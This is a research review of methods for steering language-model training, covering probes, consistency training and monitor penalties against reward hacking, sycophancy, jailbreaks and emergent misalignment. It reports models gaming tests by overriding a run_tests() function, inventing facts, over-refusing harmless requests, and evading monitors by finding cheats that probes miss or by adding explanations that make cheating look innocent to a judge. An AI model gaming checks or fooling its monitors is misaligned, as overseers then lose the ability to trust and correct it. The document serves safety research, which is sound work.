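Any constraint on training creates optimization pressure to get around it. Gradient descent tends to find whichever good solution is easiest to reach. A constraint is therefore much easier to enforce when the designer's preferred solution scores as well as getting around the constraint, because the constraint then only has to be harder to get around than that solution is to learn. If a model can do well only by getting around the constraint, the constraint has to withstand strong optimization pressure.

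A rough calculation shows the difference. Let Δ be the extra reward that the proxy earns, and let b be the strength of the learner's bias toward the proxy, in the same units. Supervision imposes a penalty q on a model that openly pursues the proxy. A model could also pursue the proxy in a way that the supervision misses, at some cost e. The intended goal wins only if

q > Δ + b and e > Δ + b.

In a tie, Δ is zero and supervision only has to outweigh the bias. In the coding environment described below, a cheating answer earns 3.5 and an honest attempt earns about 1.55 on average, so Δ is about 1.95. Giving the supervision more weight raises q but doesn't make evasion harder.

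Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks, has adopted a similar principle of not fighting gradient descent. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate-speak, which gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. Removing the "pirate" directions from the gradient doesn't stop the model from learning to talk this way, because the training text is still in pirate-speak and the model finds another way to produce it.

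### Fine-tuning that spreads bad traits

Fine-tuning a language model on narrow bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The model can fit the training data about equally well by changing its behaviour on one subject or by changing its character in general, so a defence against the general change mostly has to make training slightly more likely to produce the narrow one.

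One defence uses persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as malice. Oddly, it adds the vector for the *bad* trait to the activations during fine-tuning, then takes it away afterwards. Suppose the data call for a push of 1 along the malice direction. The weights supply w, the added vector supplies s, and the loss is

(1 − w − s)².

Without the vector, training raises w to 1. With the vector at s = 1, the loss is already zero at w = 0, so training doesn't change the weights, and removing the vector removes its effect. If researchers instead blocked the malice direction, the loss would stay at 1, and training would favor any other change that reduced it.

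*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares persona vectors with several other methods. Persona vectors reduced misalignment by about 95%. So did a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty, which doesn't use activations and instead penalizes the model when its output probabilities differ from the original model's. But it also prevented the model from learning harmless tasks that required very different answers from the original model's.

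Overall, the paper recommends mixing carefully selected safety examples into the training data, which left the model able to learn such tasks. The comparison also included LDIFS, which penalizes changes to the model's internal features, but the paper does not single it out as significantly reducing misalignment. This result therefore gives little support for supervising features in general.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests another defence that works on outputs, which mixes examples of the model describing itself into the fine-tuning data. In GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on unpopular aesthetic preferences, this reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary harmless examples. It also beat inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompts so that the model associates it with the request. The comparison doesn't control for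 the amount of training data, since the self-descriptions can add 50% more examples and inoculation prompting adds none.

### Consistent activations or consistent answers

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison between supervising activations and supervising outputs. It studies models that answer well until someone adds a misleading cue to the prompt. The cue might be the user's preference for a wrong answer, which the model then gives (sycophancy), or a role-playing story that gets the model to fulfil a harmful request (a jailbreak).

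Each training example pairs a clean prompt with a copy that contains a cue. Output consistency training takes the model's own answer to the clean prompt and trains it to give the same answer to the other one. Activation consistency training instead minimizes the average, over layers and positions in the text, of

‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²,

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. The loss covers only the closing stretch of text that both prompts share.

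Irpan and colleagues first checked that these activations affect the answers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model, they copied the activations from the clean prompt into a run with the cue. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. The rate was 65% when they copied the activations from a single layer, and 64% when they instead trained the model to produce such activations itself.

The two kinds of training did about equally well against sycophancy across five models, but the results against jailbreaks were quite different for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

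| Training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Consistent outputs | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The harmless requests looked harmful, so they tested whether a model refuses too much. Output training stopped far more attacks but also made the model refuse more of these requests. Irpan and colleagues had expected that training activations would either prove too difficult or work much better, but neither happened.

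The two losses also changed the models differently. In Gemma 3 4B, output training moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, even though it made the answers more alike. A model can therefore learn to ignore a cue without representing the two prompts more similarly.

Little in training opposes consistency training, because the model already answers the clean prompt well and no reward favours following the cue. The prompt pairs also separate the question from the cue, much as independent frames would separate the coin from the wall. But the method can only extend the model's existing behaviour. Irpan and colleagues kept only the jailbreak examples where the model refused the clean prompt. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen existing misalignment.

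### A coding task where cheating pays

ariaw, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, built an environment where the reward favours the proxy. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solves programming problems, and the environment checks each solution by calling a function named run_tests(). The model's answer can include its own version of that function, which replaces the real one and always passes. The prompt mentions the function's name but doesn't say that the model can replace it.

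Before training, the model tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, it passed 79% of the test problems by cheating. The researchers then trained a linear probe to recognise cheating from the original model's activations. Whenever the probe flagged an answer during training, they applied a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution. Cheating fell to 0%, although the probe classified only 80% of the answers correctly.

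For comparison, the researchers flipped 10% of the true labels at random. Penalties from this 90% accurate monitor left 15% cheating. They suggest that the probe may detect precursors of cheating, which would give activations an advantage over a more accurate judgement of the answer.

Chance could also explain the difference. Each condition had three training runs, and in most runs the agent either barely cheated or cheated a great deal. The 15% average came from one run with substantial cheating and two with little or none. If each run had a one-in-three chance of producing substantial cheating, all three runs in a condition would avoid it about 30% of the time. The probe also had the advantage of being trained on examples of this particular cheat, which is possible only if someone already knows about it.

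A language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the answers instead of the activations. Its accuracy during training was only about 50%, but it caught most of the cheating, and its penalties gave some protection. The trained model learned less programming than it did with the probe, probably because the judge penalised many honest answers.

These penalties affected the model only by changing the reward. The researchers did not pass gradients through the probe, so none of the penalties is an auxiliary loss.

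### The follow-up with ten runs

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, repeated the experiment with ten runs per condition and up to 400 steps. This time they trained the main probe on other datasets, with no examples of the cheat. The model cheated in most runs penalized by this probe and in most runs penalized by Qwen3 235B, a larger language model that judged the answers.

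The models first adopted forms of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Their activations shifted only later, and that shift raises the separate problem of whether the probe is still reliable. When the judge monitored them, the models learned to make cheating look innocent, and 29% of their cheating answers included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs.

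A probe trained on the cheat itself did much better. Wong and colleagues trained it on answers from three unmonitored runs. It prevented cheating completely when they repeated those runs with the penalty, and it suppressed cheating in seven other runs. This fits the earlier 0% result, but it also means the probe's success depended on knowing the cheat in advance.

In the larger experiment, monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy and random errors did at least as well as the ordinary probe and judge, even where the probe and judge were more accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a real monitor's errors because they follow patterns, unlike random errors. These results don't support the idea that a probe is better than its accuracy suggests.

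The size of the rewards explains why a fairly inaccurate monitor can work. An answer earns 0.5 if the code compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests, and the penalty is 3. Suppose a monitor is right with probability a, and an honest attempt solves the problem with probability p. The expected rewards are

cheating: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3p − 3(1 − a).

With a = 0.9 and p = 0.35, cheating earns 0.8 and an honest attempt 1.25, which are the figures that Wong and colleagues give. Setting the two equal shows that honesty pays more when

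a > 1 − p/2.

The corrected reward favours the intended goal only if the monitor is more than 82.5% accurate when the model solves 35% of the problems, or more than 90% accurate when it solves 20%. If the model finds a kind of cheating that the monitor never flags, that cheating earns the full reward of 3.5 again.

According to the formula, easier problems should also help, since they raise p. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems reduced cheating both with and without monitors. Without monitors, all runs cheated on the hard problem set, but only 60% did on the easy one. Heavier penalties were riskier. When the researchers doubled the penalty's weight and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers.

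They then applied these lessons to two other tasks. In the first, a medical chat, the patient suggests a diagnosis that is right half the time. The model earns 1 point for the right diagnosis and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. Always agreeing therefore earns 0.75 on average, so a model that ignored the suggestions would have to be right about three-quarters of the time to do as well. Whether this reward conflicts with honesty depends on how good the model is at medicine. In the second task, the model writes short biographies and can raise its total score by inventing facts.

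| Task | Change in reward hacking, best probe setup | Change, best judge setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | −22.4 percentage points | −23.2 percentage points |
| Biographies | −9 percentage points | −86.2 percentage points |

The changes are relative to training without a monitor. In the medical chat, the probe did about as well as the judge, and both brought sycophancy down to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. In the biographies, the probe hardly helped. It caught 68% of the invented facts in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during reinforcement learning. The judge, which read the text of the biographies, almost eliminated invented facts.

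The paper's claims became more cautious over time. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that better designs reduced hacking in the two new tasks from 70–100% to 0%. The November version reports only that some designs returned hacking to its level before training.

### A general direction for shortcuts

A probe that needs examples of a cheat can't be trained to detect one that nobody has seen. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked for a more general signal. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday subjects. In one pair, the first sentence proposes closing support tickets without fixing the problem, because the metric counts closures, and the second proposes fixing it. They took the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of sentence as a "shortcut" direction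 d.

The experiments used two small models in a programming environment with the same kind of loophole. Projecting an answer's activations onto d separated cheating answers from others well, even though none of the sentence pairs were about programming. Directions for deception and for awareness of being tested did so less consistently.

During training, the model writes several answers to each problem. Wu and Tang compare each answer's shortcut score with the others' and express the difference as z, the number of standard deviations above the group's average. If z is positive, they replace the reward r by

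r × (1 − α σ(z)),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. (They describe reading the score at the last token of the prompt, but that activation would be the same for every answer to the prompt, so the score presumably comes from the answer.)

The table shows how often the models cheated and what share of problems they solved on a version of the test without the loophole.

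| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheated | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheated | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Reward reduced by shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Removing the direction from the activations was the least effective of the three interventions, as Goodfire's principle would predict. Reducing the reward did better than the judge, which is the best result here for supervising activations rather than outputs. But Wu and Tang deliberately gave the judge only a general description of cheating, while they tuned α on Phi-4-mini. The differences from the judge are also only 7 to 9 percentage points, and they report no measure of variation between runs.

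The results at different values of α show how strongly the reward for cheating works against the supervision. With α = 1, an answer whose score is one standard deviation above average keeps 27% of its reward. A successful cheat with that score still earns about 0.94, more than the 0.5 for code that compiles but fails. Phi-4-mini cheated 84.0% of the time at this setting. With α = 2, every answer with an above-average score earns zero or less, and cheating fell to 24.9%. Raising α further made little difference.

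Some cheating may have survived because the method compares answers to the same problem with one another. If every answer cheats, those with below-average shortcut scores still keep their full reward.

### When the probe supplies the reward

Sometimes designers have no easy way to reward the behaviour they want. Checking a model's factual claims, for example, takes a strong judge with web search. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as a substitute, working with Gemma-3-12B-IT, whose activations contained fairly reliable information about which of its own claims were false.

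One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning rewards high scores. These scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations.

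The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, or false claims, than the original model. Prasad and colleagues attribute 35 percentage points of this reduction to the model making fewer false claims in the rest of an answer after a correction was inserted, 13 to the corrections themselves, and only 10 to the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. The original model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations when the researchers gave it the same monitoring and inserted the corrections.

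The 10 points are still interesting as a change in behaviour, because the reward applied only to retractions and corrections, never to the original answers. The trained model made as many claims as before, so it hadn't just become more reticent, and it did about as well on standard tests of ability.

The main advantage of the probes was their lower cost. Scoring with them for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Choosing the best of 256 possible corrections by probe also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's written scores. Gemma's activations contained information that was missing from those scores, which is a good reason to use the activations when no better judge is affordable.

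### Rewarding the right reason to use a tool

A supervisor can also judge an agent's decisions directly. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 math questions, where running code helps. They added an irrelevant cue to the factual questions, such as a label that resembled a reference to a web index. The reward depended only on the final answer. An unnecessary search usually doesn't lower the reward, so an agent that searches whenever it sees the cue can score as well as one that searches when it needs to.

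This is close to a language-model version of the coin problem. The separating test adds the web-index cue to questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in training. The agent searched 40.1% of the time with the cue and 0.9% without it.

Yang and colleagues then used a small language model, GPT-5 Nano, to classify each tool use as necessary or unnecessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. The cue's effect on GSM8K fell from 39.2 percentage points to zero with no loss of accuracy, and the effects of two other cues fell nearly to zero. These are strong results for such a simple intervention, as expected when it only has to favor one behavior over another that would otherwise earn the same reward. However, never searching is the right policy on mathematical questions, so an agent that had stopped searching altogether would also pass this test.

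Using a cue that told the agent how to format its answer, they also varied how often the cue appeared when the agent needed to search.

| Share of cued examples that called for search | Extra searches on the main mathematics test when the cue was present |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 percentage points |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

The shortcut was clear at 80% and gone at 70%. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain, and it may differ for other cues. In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels already helped a lot.

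Not all the cues produced shortcuts. When the researchers put programming cues on the mathematical questions, the agent didn't start running code on factual ones. It had improved at factual questions during training but not at mathematics, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well. A search for shortcuts early in training might therefore find none.

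### Keeping the model's usual answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, suppressed cheating without detecting it. They trained Qwen3-4B in the run_tests() environment with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before each problem) that called the model a programmer. During training, they also penalised changes in the model's answers without a system prompt, using the KL divergence from the original model. They call this persona-preserving regularization.

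| Training | Solved, programmer prompt | Cheated, programmer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| Reward only | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| KL penalty with the programmer prompt | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| KL penalty without a system prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Both penalties almost eliminated cheating. The penalty without a system prompt seemed to preserve more of the gain in programming, but scores varied by several percentage points between runs, so that advantage is uncertain.

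Surprisingly, this light constraint overcame a reward that strongly favours cheating. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty keeps the model from trying the cheat often enough for the reward to reinforce it. This is plausible because the proxy's extra reward has no effect on training until the model finds the proxy, and the model rarely cheats at first. At a rate of 0.09% and 256 answers per step, it tries the cheat about once every four steps.

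Another experiment supports this explanation. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of cheating, so that it didn't have to discover how to cheat, the same kind of penalty did not stop it from learning to do so. The model still cheated 74.2% of the time with the system prompt used in training, although the penalty reduced cheating from 69.5% to 10.7% with other prompts.

Zhao and colleagues also found a link between representation and generalization. They fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, each with a fixed system prompt. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the prompt moved the model's activations from their usual values. The farther the activations moved, the more the new behaviour stayed confined to that prompt (correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). Training the model to give its usual answers under a special prompt reduced this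 distance, and behaviours learned later under that prompt generalized more widely. This training changed both the answers and the activations, so the result doesn't prove that the activations caused the wider generalization.

Researchers can also constrain a model's weights. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model briefly on clean examples, then allowed reinforcement learning to change the weights only along the main directions in which that first training had moved them. On mathematics problems with a loophole, a model trained without the constraint began to exploit the loophole within about 50 steps. The strictest version of the constraint prevented this for the full 400 steps, and looser versions did so for about 200.

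### New situations or the same loophole

Most of these experiments show that supervision can suppress a behaviour, which is weaker evidence than a change in how the model generalizes would be. The table lists what differed between training and testing.

| Study | What was new in the test |
|---|---|
| *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* | Subjects outside the fine-tuning data |
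| Irpan and colleagues | Other sets of questions, and some unfamiliar jailbreaks |
| Yang and colleagues | The cue appeared on questions that didn't need search |
| Prasad and colleagues | Ordinary answers, when training had rewarded only corrections |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three other system prompts, with the same loophole |
| *Steering RL Training* | Other problems and function names, with the same loophole |
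| Wu and Tang | Other problems, with the same loophole |
| Wong and colleagues | Other problems, with the same loophole |

Zhao and colleagues' test is demanding, because the model trained with the reward alone cheated 53.6% of the time even when the system prompt forbade it. Their penalty reduced this to zero. But none of the last four studies gave the trained model a different way to cheat, such as editing a file of expected answers, so a model that had learned only not to redefine a test function would do well in all of them.

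The better tests of transfer come mainly from near-ties, and in those tests supervising outputs usually worked as well as supervising activations, or better. Of these experiments, only the one by Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a correct reward that did not distinguish the intended policy from the proxy, and it supervised decisions.

Their setup would suit a test of activation supervision. A researcher could keep the cue on every factual question and replace the judge with an auxiliary loss for predicting, from the activations just before the agent chooses a tool, whether the question needs a search. As with the coin, the labels would have to come from unrewarded questions where the cue is independent of whether a search is needed, and a control group would get shuffled labels. If only the agents trained with true labels ignored the cue on new mathematical questions and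 still searched when a factual question required it, supervising the representation would have changed what they generalized.

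## Checking that the goal changed and not only the measurement

A falling auxiliary loss or a more accurate probe doesn't show that an agent's goal has changed, because training may have optimised those numbers directly. The experimenter needs evidence from a measurement that training could not have optimised.

### Five checks, in order

The first check is how the agents behave on a separating test, because behaviour defines the goal. If supervised and unsupervised agents make the same choices when the coin and the end of the level are apart, the goal hasn't changed, regardless of the probe results. Researchers must not use the test levels to train the agent, choose λ, or decide which version of the agent to keep.

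Choosing a version of a model by its score can inflate that score, which is easy to overlook. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training Qwen3-14B, a language model, against probes for dishonesty. For each type of probe, the researchers looked for the version with the highest honesty score among those that kept at least 95% of the model's general ability. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63, 0.70 or 0.75, depending on the probe, but the same 100 questions were used to choose the version and to report its score. Selection and chance could easily explain the gap between 0.70 and 0.75, though they can hardly explain the rise from 0.47 to 0.75.

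The next check is a causal intervention on the supervised feature. The experimenter edits the activations to represent the coin on the other side and counts how often the agent reverses direction. A shift in action probabilities isn't enough, because the coin could affect the toy agent's decision while the agent still ran right. Making the same edit to the wall's representation should not change a coin-seeking agent's direction. Random edits of equal size again serve as a control.

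Third, the experimenter trains a fresh probe after the agent's training, using frames that the auxiliary head never saw. The test for success depends on the purpose of the supervision. A coin loss should make the coin easier to decode from the agent's representations than it is in unsupervised agents. If the supervision was meant to stop a behaviour such as lying, a fresh probe should still detect lies, so that someone can audit the model later.

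For language models, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) recommends comparing any new probe with a classifier given only the text, on prompts whose wording doesn't reveal the answer. The paper excluded models trained only by reinforcement learning because the available ones had activations almost identical to the original model's (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998). A probe's success on such models is weak evidence that it would still work after training that changed the activations more.

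Fourth, the agent's capability should stay the same. Prasad and colleagues used probes to reward a model for correcting its false claims. After training, its scores on most standard tests barely changed, though its score on one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

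Standard tests can miss damage in the situations that the supervision targets. The probe-training study also trained two models to stop complying with harmful requests. The selected versions kept at least 95% of their general ability, but many of their answers to harmful requests were garbled, and at most 1% were explicit refusals. In CoinRun, an experimenter should check for deaths and aimless movement on the separating levels as well as the ordinary ones.

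The last check is to repeat the training with several seeds and compare runs, not episodes. Suppose every supervised agent goes for the coin more often than every unsupervised one. If supervision had no effect, the probability of this would be 1 in 20 with three agents in each group and 1 in 252 with five.

Treating episodes as independent when they aren't can make weak evidence look strong. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) report a gain of 2.8 percentage points on arithmetic puzzles in their Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. The gain was significant when they pooled all 8,000 answers (p < 0.001), but not when they used one answer per problem (p ≈ 0.18). Neither p-value accounts for variation between training runs.

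### Controls for the supervision itself

An extra head might change an agent's behaviour regardless of what it predicts, so one control group should predict an irrelevant target of equal size. In CoinRun, the experimenter could draw a coloured patch at a random place on every labelled frame and have this group predict the patch's two coordinates, with the same head, λ and range of values. The other groups would see the same frames, including the patch.

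Shuffled coin labels, the control proposed earlier, are a weaker match than the patch. Nothing in the image predicts them, so the head learns to output their average, and after that, training it no longer changes the encoder in any consistent direction. The patch gives the encoder something to learn that is unrelated to the goal. Lampinen and colleagues found no benefit from random sentences. They also tried a closer match, sentences that described objects in the room but ignored the agent's own behaviour, and these helped much less than sentences that responded to it.

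Another group of agents should be trained with rewards based on the same labels, since supervision needs to outperform this simpler method. A designer can use the coin coordinates to detect when the player has reached the coin, so this group could play the levels that the labelled frames come from and earn reward for getting it.

The few comparisons of this kind slightly favour supervision. Lampinen and colleagues tried using information about the objects to set the reward. They gave the agent a cue such as "blue" and rewarded it for choosing a matching object. The agent learned the odd-one-out task less effectively this way than by predicting sentences, but the comparison measured competence, not a choice between goals.

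*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares training against probes with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one written answer to another. Both methods used the same labelled pairs of harmful and harmless answers. Training against probes gave a better balance of safety and general ability when there were few pairs, but the two methods were about equal with 5,000. Training against probes is therefore still useful when labels are expensive.

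Designers can also use a probe to choose training data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a language model, OLMo 2 7B, that began to comply with some harmful requests during preference training. Goodfire used a probe to identify the training examples responsible, and retraining without them significantly reduced the behaviour. A trial of supervision on language models could include models trained on data filtered this way as another comparison group.

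### Reading the combined results

Suppose that agents trained without supervision of their representations turn back for a coin behind them in 10% of levels, and that a newly trained probe on their activations correctly predicts which side the coin is on in 60% of frames. The table gives four possible results for supervised agents with unchanged capability. All the numbers are invented.

| Fresh probe | Agents turn back | What it means |
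|---|---|---|
| Up, to 95% | More often, 80% | Supervision probably changed the goal. Reversing the coin's position in the activations should now reverse the agent's direction. |
| Up, to 95% | No change, 10% | The agent represents the coin but doesn't pursue it. Supervision changed only the measurement. |
| Flat, 60% | More often, 80% | Something changed the goal, but perhaps not the coin representation. The extra frames may be responsible, or the probe may be reading the wrong layer. |
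| Flat, 60% | No change, 10% | The supervision didn't take effect, so the trial says nothing about whether representing the coin would change the goal. |

The control groups can show that the first interpretation is wrong. If agents that predicted the coloured patch also turn back in 80% of levels, the coin labels weren't the cause. If only the agents with coin labels turn back, the labels mattered, and the experimenter should look for the coin in other layers or with a nonlinear probe. The third row needs the same comparison.

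If the probe was already 95% accurate before supervision, as it might be for the cheese in the maze agent, we should expect its accuracy to change little. The experimenter then needs the intervention to tell whether the feature affects the agent's decision more than before.

### Whether probes survive training

Models can learn to satisfy a monitor without changing the behaviour it is supposed to detect. Several experiments have measured how often a probe remains useful after researchers use it in training.

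In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a small language model, Gemma-3-1B, to answer toxic online comments politely. The model wrote five answers to each comment, and a probe picked the least and most toxic as a pair for DPO. For a comparison model, a text classifier picked the pairs. They then tested held-out probes, which were trained in advance on other data and never used to pick answers, and probes retrained from scratch after the model's training. The table gives the AUC for each kind of probe, the same ranking measure as the AUROC for the chest X-rays (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

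| What picked the answers | Toxic answers after training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three methods reduced toxicity from 23%. Surprisingly, probes worked better on the models trained with probes than on the model trained with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to choose between answers by their probe scores may lead a model to preserve the distinction the probe detects. They did not test this explanation, and each result comes from a single training run. With 100 test prompts, the differences in toxicity could also be due to chance.

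Adding the probe's score directly to the loss worked less well. Ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the model's toxicity from 22% to 38%, and the probe penalty reduced that only to 35%. The penalty lowered the AUC of the probe used in training from 0.974 to 0.942, but a retrained probe reached 0.973, so the information the probe detected was still there.

The later study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, supports the same conclusion for frozen probes, which stay fixed while the model trains. The probe loss fell to zero, but a measure of harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers refitted the probes after every update, harmfulness fell substantially. Fresh probes detected harmfulness about as well after training (AUC 0.85 to 0.90) as before (0.88 to 0.89).

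Fresh probes did equally well on the models trained against frozen probes, and those models were still harmful. So when a fresh probe works, an auditor can still detect the behaviour, but the behaviour has not necessarily improved. Detection was also weaker on unfamiliar material. On the questions that measured honesty, fresh probes scored only 0.69 to 0.72 after training, but they had scored only 0.73 on the original model.

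Yeung and Ramaswamy found a clear failure. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on puzzles that ask for an equation combining a few given numbers to reach a target. A linear probe separated correct solutions from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.98. They then used the probe's estimate as the only reward, while an exact checker recorded which solutions were actually correct without affecting training.

In a run that began with a well-trained model, the probe's average estimate rose to 0.99 while the checker's average score fell from 0.57 to 0.32. In a run that began with a less trained model, accuracy fell from 29.0% to 7.3%. This is a worse version of the outcome in the second row of the table of outcomes, because the behaviour deteriorated while the measurement became nearly perfect.

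The same probe was useful when training didn't depend on it. Using it to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Multiplying its estimate by the checker's score also did no harm, because a wrong answer could then get very little reward.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also pushed the model's activations along the probe's direction, before and after training with the probe as reward. Before training, this did no better than pushing in a random direction. After training, accuracy was 8.3 points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one, while another direction correlated with correctness had no such effect. They conclude that training made the probe's direction partly control correctness, which it had previously only predicted.

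The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The test used only about 100 partial solutions, so the push's 8-point advantage over a random push could be chance, and a stronger push along the same direction did 5 points worse than a random one. The original push barely improved on no push (25.3% against 23.7%), so most of its advantage arose because the random push lowered accuracy to 17.0%. Still, the design is a good model for the causal check because it applies the same intervention before and after training and includes two control directions.

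Prasad and colleagues' probes held up much better. In one run, the scoring probes chose good corrections about equally well whether they read the original model's activations or the trained model's. The probes that detect false claims also still worked on the trained model. Of the claims they flagged, 85% were false, though they caught only 56% of all false claims.

Two differences from the puzzle experiment may explain this. First, admitting uncertainty is easy for a language model, whereas solving the puzzles is hard for a very small one, so earning a high reward honestly was easier. Second, Prasad and colleagues multiplied the probe's score by a judge's ratings of the text, much as Yeung and Ramaswamy's successful version multiplied it by the checker's score.

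### The dispute over using internals in training

Researchers disagree about whether to train on a model's internals. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training with interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output and reserve interpretability tools for catching misbehaviour.

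The critics' best argument is that training on internals can make the last check on the result unreliable. This argument doesn't assume that such training always fails. A developer who trains on outputs can still inspect the model's written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still inspect the activations. After training on the activations, a reading that shows no problem could mean that the model behaves well or that the reading has stopped working, and the developer has nothing deeper to inspect. Some critics add that companies tend to adopt whatever seems to work until someone proves it harmful, so the research itself could lead to premature use.

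Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends the research but does not recommend using the method on today's most advanced models. He argues that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internals are a more fragile stand-in than outputs. He adds that training might ruin a linear probe for one concept while other concepts stay readable or other kinds of probe still work. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test that critics want to protect.

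Nanda worries more about probes that developers keep retraining, because repeated retraining might produce a model that no such probe can read. In the ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments, the probes that changed behaviour were refitted during training, and fresh linear probes still worked afterwards. When the researchers retrained the probe from scratch at every step, some later layers became harder to read. Training lasted at most 50 steps and included a penalty for drifting from the original model, so these results don't rule out the problem in longer training.

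Goodfire's principle of not fighting gradient descent comes with the condition that developers should train with one set of tools and test with another. The split is practical because tools used in training must use little compute, whereas a test before release can use slow tools that need much more. But Goodfire acknowledges that the proposal is untested and that many interpretability tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent things. If training makes one of those assumptions false, both sets of tools may fail.

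Byrnes agrees with the critics about straightforward uses in language models. He makes an exception for systems that keep beliefs and desires in separate parts and update them differently, as he thinks the brain does. People feel for a distant friend because they *believe* the friend is suffering, so their reward system must in some sense read their beliefs. If the reward then changes only desires, it can't directly train the beliefs to become unreadable. He later corrected the argument because such a system could still reinforce misbehaviour that first arose by chance and went undetected. Ordinary language models lack this separation, although gradient routing, which confines learning to chosen parts of a network, might create it.

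A more general condition comes from *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a blog post that reviews the evidence. Whatever measures a developer trains on, some uncorrelated measures should remain for validation. The post also explains why a probe in the reward may be safer than a probe in the loss. Common reinforcement learning methods update a model in the direction

average of (r − λp) × ∇ log π,

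where r is the ordinary reward, p the probe's score, and ∇ log π the change in the weights that would make the model's answer more likely. The score p only scales how strongly each answer is encouraged or discouraged. If p is a term in the loss instead, the update contains ∇p, so training adjusts the activations directly to lower the score. The puzzle experiment shows that keeping the probe in the reward doesn't make it safe.

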